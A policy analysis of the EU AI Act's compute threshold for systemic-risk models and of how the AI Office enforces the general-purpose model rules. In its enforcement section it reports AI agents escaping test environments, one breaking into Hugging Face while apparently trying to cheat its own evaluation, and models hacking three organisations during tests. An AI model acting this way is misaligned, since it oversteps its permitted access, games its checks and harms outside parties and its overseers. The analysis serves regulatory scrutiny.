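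*Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. The Commission's guidelines partly address these methods by counting the compute that went into reused models, but they do not count the compute a finished model uses to answer users.

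### Reasoning at the time of use

Many models can now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, or make several attempts and choose the best. A model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token, needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP. A million tokens of reasoning take a thousand times as much, about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong, even though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

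Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more computation to run a model below a legal threshold could make it as powerful as models above it. The main limit at the time was that many techniques stopped improving results beyond a certain amount of computation. But Ord also reproduced results from ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a reasoning test, in which performance kept improving as compute rose by a factor of 10,000.

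Adding this computation to the legal total would be awkward, because users decide how long a model reasons and the amount varies by task. Ord tentatively suggested two training thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for models in general and a much lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This idea is hard to apply to the EU's present threshold of 10^25, because a second threshold a hundred times lower would be 10^23, which is already the Commission's indicative threshold for any general-purpose model.

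Erben and colleagues would exclude computation used for reasoning when a model is run from the threshold. They argue that companies further down the value chain adopt these techniques, while the threshold is for developers. This is only partly true, because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had already built reasoning into models they released before the study came out. The study does count such computation when it happens during training.

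A company could also run a model below the threshold extensively for its own research. *Beyond Training* points out that the Act's exceptions for internal use make this harder to regulate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that Chapter V covers models but not AI systems. A product may combine a modest model with search, other software and long reasoning, but the compute test applies only to the model.

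### More models above the line each year

The training compute of the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If a developer's best model used 10^25 FLOP and the developer's training compute then grew 4.5-fold a year, its best model three years later would use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that matched the leading models at the start would then be about a ninetieth of the compute they use.

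Nobody knows precisely how many models this brings into the class. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, with a range of 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months.

Each extra model adds a model report for the AI Office to read and more work for a provider whose model may be much less capable than the best models.

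The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the use of compute thresholds as well as the level at which they are set. The Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems that took account of their context. Lawmakers added the thresholds after large models such as the one behind ChatGPT appeared. CERRE regards these "unidimensional" tests as a significant departure from the original approach.

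### Two aims that need different thresholds

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while growth in compute is a reason to raise it. Which reason matters more depends on what the threshold is for.

A regulator might want to cover every model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result (a rate used only for illustration), the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026. Another regulator might want to cover only the most advanced models. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, those would use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, roughly 2,500 times the first regulator's threshold.

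The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports moving the threshold with the frontier. Erben and colleagues agree, and would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower it to catch older capabilities only as a last resort.

The choice is harder for safety. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after a rival releases a better model, although the danger may fall as defences improve.

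### The alternatives

| Test | When regulators can apply it | Main gap | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher compute threshold | Before training | Strong models that took little compute | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Capability benchmarks | After training | Abilities that the tests miss or the model conceals | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Reach | After release | Dangerous models with few users | Designation under Annex XIII, which a delegated act can update |
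| Company size or spending | At any time | Small companies with dangerous models | New legislation |

**A higher threshold** has the broadest known support. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code's safety and security chapter, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, so the experts presumably wanted a more usable one.

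The governments and the experts have different reasons for supporting a higher compute threshold. It would ease the burden on European developers, but it would also let a small regulator spend more time on the most capable models, as SaferAI's Chloé Touzet asked the AI Office to do.

Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example to a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen just below it. Such a rule keeps pace with the market but makes planning difficult, because one company's training run can change another's duties. It also gives the leading companies a reason to disclose their training runs strategically.

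According to the study, the Commission can deal with strong models that fall below a higher threshold by designating them. This solution is weaker than it sounds because the Commission has not yet announced any designations.

**Capability benchmarks** would directly measure high-impact capabilities, which are the legal criterion. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities*, a study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, combines several general benchmarks into a single score. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which models differ most. The Commission could then set a cut-off on that score.

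Erben and colleagues list several difficulties with testing models. Scores depend on how testers phrase a question, and a model may fail a task it could do with better prompting. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a test, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Because the tests need a finished model, they give no warning before training.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether existing benchmarks test for the 13 capabilities listed in the code, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and its nine "propensities", meaning tendencies such as bias or hallucination. The researchers reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, and selected five of them plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

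An AI model then labelled each question by the capability or propensity it tests. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. On average, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the code concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

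The gap was real, but the choice of benchmarks exaggerated it. The researchers left out coding tests, which are somewhat relevant to hacking and automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio's tests, although their own review showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The sorting may also be flawed. A benchmark written to detect social bias supplies 30% of the questions, yet bias is not one of the two dominant categories. Better public tests have since appeared, including tests for loss of control in the index hosted by EuroSafeAI.

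Prandi and colleagues' finding also undermines some uses of benchmarks more than others. General exams can rank models by overall ability, which is roughly what the test for high-impact capabilities requires, but they can't show that a model is safe. Adding safety benchmarks, as another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes, may help less than hoped, because research that Prandi and colleagues cite found that general capability often explains high safety scores.

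Reach best fits the concerns of rights groups, because harms such as discrimination grow with the number of people a model affects. A higher compute threshold would not address these concerns, and could release the provider of a widely used model from duties it has now. Reach is a poor test for the dangers that concern safety groups, because one user may be enough for a biological attack.

**Duties attached to companies** would avoid many arguments about where one model ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues attribute several of their measurement problems to a "model-focused" approach, and frequent updates make these problems worse. If the law covered a company because of its size or AI spending, it could apply to the company's distilled models and internal systems as well as its largest model.

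The EU already takes a related approach to large platforms in the Digital Services Act. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A company test alone would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model, and it could cover a large company whose models are harmless. Combining it with a test of individual models would solve some of these problems, but the EU would have to rewrite Articles 51 and 55, which apply to each model separately.

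### How the Commission can change the test

Article 51(3) of the Act provides that the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, so the Commission has considerable room to decide that no change is needed yet.

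The provision gives algorithmic improvements and greater hardware efficiency as possible reasons for a change, without specifying its direction. The power to "supplement" suggests the Commission can add a benchmark test alongside compute. Its legal case for abolishing the compute presumption would be much weaker.

Article 52(4) separately allows the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could, for instance, define "registered business user" or assign weights to the criteria.

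Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. They can block the act but not amend it.

By early December 2026, the Commission had used neither power, and there was no public sign of a draft. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, despite almost two years of requests:

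- **January 2025.** France asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties would begin to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, had obtained the French paper.
- **July 2025.** The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update at the AI Board's meeting of 18 September. It preferred to keep the matter apart from its wider simplification of digital laws.
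- **February 2026.** An internal Commission document gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) puts a review of the compute threshold among the priorities.
- **April 2026.** The Commission had still not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one.

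The February priorities fit together badly. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will rely more on designation to cover capable models trained with less compute, and clearer criteria would make its designation decisions easier to defend.

Delaying a change to the threshold is defensible because companies plan training runs months ahead, and a provider that has just built its compliance work around 10^25 may not welcome a new number. But the compute used to train frontier models roughly doubles every six months, so the longer the delay, the further the threshold falls behind.

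The procedure is too slow for the reviews that Erben and colleagues propose. The Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of feedback. Together with the three months for objections, this takes about four of the six months between reviews, not counting the time needed to draft the text. A delegated act that set a formula instead of a number would avoid repeating the process, but it is uncertain whether Article 51(3) allows this.

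### Where outside groups can comment

Under Recital 111, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts about the threshold. The recital does not set a procedure or give any group a right to a reply.

Civil society, companies, academics and public authorities could respond to the 2025 consultation on the Commission's guidelines until 22 May, according to EU Reporter. The experts in the Joint Research Centre's pool also contributed. Guidelines can explain how to count compute, but they cannot change a number in the Act.

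The feedback period on a draft delegated act would be the most direct opportunity. The Commission recently held a similar period for the draft implementing regulation on model evaluations and fines, from 12 March to 9 April 2026 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for significant improvements. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, supported several of the provisions and made seven recommendations to strengthen the rest.

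Groups can also lobby national governments, whose experts the Commission must consult, and later ask members of Parliament to object. A successful objection would leave the 10^25 threshold in place, so it would help a group that opposes a higher threshold more than one that wants a better test.

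## How the rules are enforced and how outside groups press for it

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so outside groups now have to persuade it to use that power as well as comment on what the rules should be. Only the Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no national regulator can take over if it does nothing. By early December, the Commission had sent companies formal questions but had not announced a formal investigation, an order or a fine.

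### From a request for information to a fine

The powers form a rough sequence. The Future of Life Institute describes it on its reference site, as does Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition | Effect of signing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documentation and any other information it needs | It must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Fewer requests, and for less detail |
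| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or have independent experts do so, with access to source code if needed | The provider's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | No exemption, but a thorough model report may make a test unnecessary |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern | No exemption, but the code shows what the provider promised |
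| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | The Commission must consider it necessary and appropriate | No exemption |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach | The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount |

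Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that its new model gives hackers little help. The Office asks for the test results and finds that the provider never tested the model without its safeguards. The Office then appoints experts, whose tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The Commission can then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to restrict the hacking features to vetted customers, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. If the provider refuses, the Commission can require safeguards or take the model off the EU market.

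The Commission can fine a provider before this sequence ends. It can do so if the provider ignores an information request, refuses access to a model, fails to carry out a corrective measure, or breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute thinks the last ground probably covers breaches of procedural duties, such as the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model.

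The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined at most 3%, which Christoph puts at over €9 billion. According to Mondaq, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a small firm is unlikely to face the maximum for a late reply.

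Signing the code mostly affects the early steps of enforcement. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust", and Christoph expected Meta to face heavier scrutiny for not signing. But signing doesn't make a provider immune, and the two companies under the most pressure so far, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole code.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already described the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen published that weekend.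 Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quotes the post.

The requests went to two groups:

- **Developers of some of the most advanced models.** The AI Office asked how they protect their models against theft, whether by people or by AI, including through the physical security of their facilities. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release.
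- **Companies with gaps in their copyright and training-data disclosures.** These had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The AI Office asked them to explain how they comply.

Euractiv and Mondaq report that "more than 30" companies are in the copyright group, while Borak and Boursorama give that figure for all recipients. Borak reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it really asks more of companies that have not signed the code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

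Outside researchers had already found that some training summaries were missing. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that 39 summaries were public and that about 20 more models should have had one, not counting models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. A Euractiv article featured the count and also quoted the AI Office, so the Office probably knew of it before sending the requests, though it may have had its own list too. This duty is unusually easy for outsiders to monitor because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

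The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for AI *systems*, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a false answer. Mondaq treats requests to *model* providers as binding. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure in practice. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

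### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and was trying to cheat on its own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

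Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes this to Irregular, a testing partner that had misconfigured an environment meant to be simulated and left it connected to the internet. The methods were fairly simple, such as exploiting weak passwords.

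Officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. Both companies also supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it.

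In November, the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that the Commission had received the replies by 24 November.

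On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

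### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider places it on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies here.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, said in September that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report, quotes their complaint that this leaves people and companies in Europe at the mercy of dangerous experiments. They wanted the gap closed, but the companies' lawyers could also quote them to argue that the Act does not cover this work, since Benifei led the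 Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official says the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, but Article 2(8) gives it little support. The article's exclusion depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, and a provider has not done so when a model breaks out of a test.

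The Commission has other arguments available:

- **The model may already have been on sale.** Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering it in the EU in July, Article 2(8) would not exclude tests of it. The Commission's guidelines also treat later versions as part of the same model, so the argument could extend to an unreleased update.
- **Article 55 covers risks from development.** KultureGeek points out that providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks linked to developing them. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that "development" here means further work on a model already on the market.
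- **The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.** An agent attacking live servers is certainly acting in the real world. But the companies meant to run closed tests, and the Act's definition of real-world testing describes planned trials of AI systems, so this argument is probably the weakest.

The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that predates its power to impose fines. They had disclosed these incidents by the end of July, before the enforcement powers began, although their duties had already applied for almost a year. The November questions partly avoid this problem because they cover what the companies have changed since.

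If a court rejects the Commission's reading, a provider could run risky tests on an unreleased model without any duty under Chapter V to make them safe. Other laws would still apply. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that the EU also has rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Like the four MEPs, Pandit regrets that the EU did not adopt rules on AI companies' liability for damage they cause.

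### What complaints can set in motion

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced three reporting tools. The Act also lets people complain to national authorities.

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | The Office can look into the system, but the tool does not cover model providers' duties |
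| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider, anonymously if they wish | AI systems and models | The Office decides whether to act |
| Downstream providers' complaints | Those who build AI systems on a model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | The Commission examines the complaint and decides whether to act |
| Complaint to a national authority | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the Act, though it is unsettled whether this includes model duties | The authority must take it into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers |

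None of these channels lets an outsider force the Commission to request information, test a model or impose a fine.

The channel for downstream providers is the most direct way to complain about a model. The European Commission requires a signed form with the complainant's contact details, the reasons for the complaint and enough information to assess the alleged breach. The complainant must also explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. According to Mondaq, a complaint does not determine liability, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

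A company that depends on a model may hesitate to complain about its supplier, even though the Commission promises confidentiality. Civil society groups may have less to lose, and some could complain as downstream providers themselves. The Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, and a provider does not have to charge for its system. A charity that offers the public a legal-advice chatbot built on a commercial model would therefore probably qualify, and could complain about missing documentation or an inadequate risk assessment.

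Whether people can complain about models to a national authority depends on how one reads Article 85. The article lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority", the national body that checks AI systems. This may mean only the authority responsible for the product in question. The Future of Life Institute suggests that it could also mean the authority in the complainant's own country, which would allow complaints about models. That authority could then ask the Commission to use its powers, if it needed this for its own work. No authority or court has confirmed this reading.

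Groups that cannot use the downstream channel can still take their evidence to the scientific panel, which can raise a qualified alert.

### The letters of July and November 2026

Groups also press the Commission through public letters. In July 2026, SaferAI and other civil society organisations and researchers wrote to Virkkunen and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Soares reported that they urged the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and to impose penalties where appropriate, arguing that the credibility of the whole regime depended on it.

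SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The groups wanted to make their case before the first decisions so that it would not look like later criticism of them. Touzet added that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". The Hugging Face attack, which became public around the same time, was such a warning about loss of control, but not about biological risks.

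A Commission official told Soares, in a press comment rather than a reply to the letter, that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The August requests fit the letter's demand for early action, but the AI Office had been preparing to use its powers for months, so the letter may have made little difference to the timing. The Commission has not yet imposed any of the penalties the groups called for.

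The November letter was more specific. The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, addressed it to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state or government meet. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically in 2026. They pointed to the cyberattack capabilities of the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, and to loss-of-control incidents in which AI systems had attacked European IT systems. They made three demands:

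1. The EU should enforce the Act and the code fully. It should follow up the information requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.
2. It should build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their figures for training compute and their evaluation results.
3. It should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

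The demand for verification addresses a weakness in the rules, because providers estimate their own training compute and choose their own outside evaluators. The Commission already has some of the legal power needed. It can ask a provider for the records behind a compute figure, and it can repeat the provider's tests if the information it received was insufficient. But a request under Article 91 goes to the model's provider, so if the provider rented its chips, the AI Office would have to get the cloud company's records through the provider or rely on the cloud company's cooperation. Repeating the tests would also take specialists, computing power and secure facilities, so meeting this demand depends mostly on capacity.

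The European Council does not enforce the AI Act and cannot order the Commission to open a case. National leaders can still give the Commission political support against US pressure, and their governments help set the EU budget that pays for the AI Office. The letter also argued that its proposals would benefit European companies, which may appeal to governments worried about the cost of regulation. The letter had received no public reply by early December.

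### Staff, trade pressure and the case for dialogue

According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. In July, the Commission told Soares that 38 people worked in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen had told Parliament that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 12 developers with models above the compute threshold, so a unit of 36 has about three people per developer. The Omnibus has also given the Office more AI systems to supervise.

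KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report from 31 July, describes 38 additional people as part of the Office's expansion. Soares notes that the Commission has only proposed these posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. Christoph notes that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

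More staff would not solve every problem with access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got permission to test Mythos only after months of negotiation, because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. Article 92 now lets the Commission demand access to a model for an evaluation, but an American company might then face conflicting orders from the Commission and the US government. The Commission's position would be weaker still if the company did not offer the model in the EU.

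The US government also objects to EU fines on American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The EU official who spoke to AFP acknowledged that Europe's heavy dependence on American technology makes confrontation harder. Benifei wants the EU to develop its own chips and cloud services, but that would take years.

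There is no public evidence that trade pressure has stopped an AI Act case. The planned proceedings suggest that the Commission is willing to take some risk, and it has fined Google under another law despite the threats. Pressure might still affect how quickly the Commission acts or how large a fine it imposes, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

The Commission's preference for dialogue predates these incidents. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when these are not sufficient. The Commission expected the dialogues to continue after August and, if anything, to intensify.

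There are good reasons for this approach. A small office can learn more from a cooperative company's engineers than from documents prepared by its lawyers. A company can also fix a weakness within weeks, whereas a contested fine could take years to resolve in court. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Act requires them to report serious incidents anyway, but they might be more reluctant to do so if every disclosure led to a formal case. A regulator also has reason to choose its first case carefully, because losing on the research exclusion could limit what it can do about later incidents.

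Informal contact has already failed in some cases. The AI Office sent formal requests about copyright partly because companies had not answered its informal ones. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Civil society groups also cannot see what a company promises in a private dialogue or whether it keeps the promise. Binding commitments under Article 93 would be better, since the Commission could enforce them. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

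Enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that the Commission can open formal cases against companies and still keep talking to them. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but in Christoph's view they made platforms take compliance more seriously.
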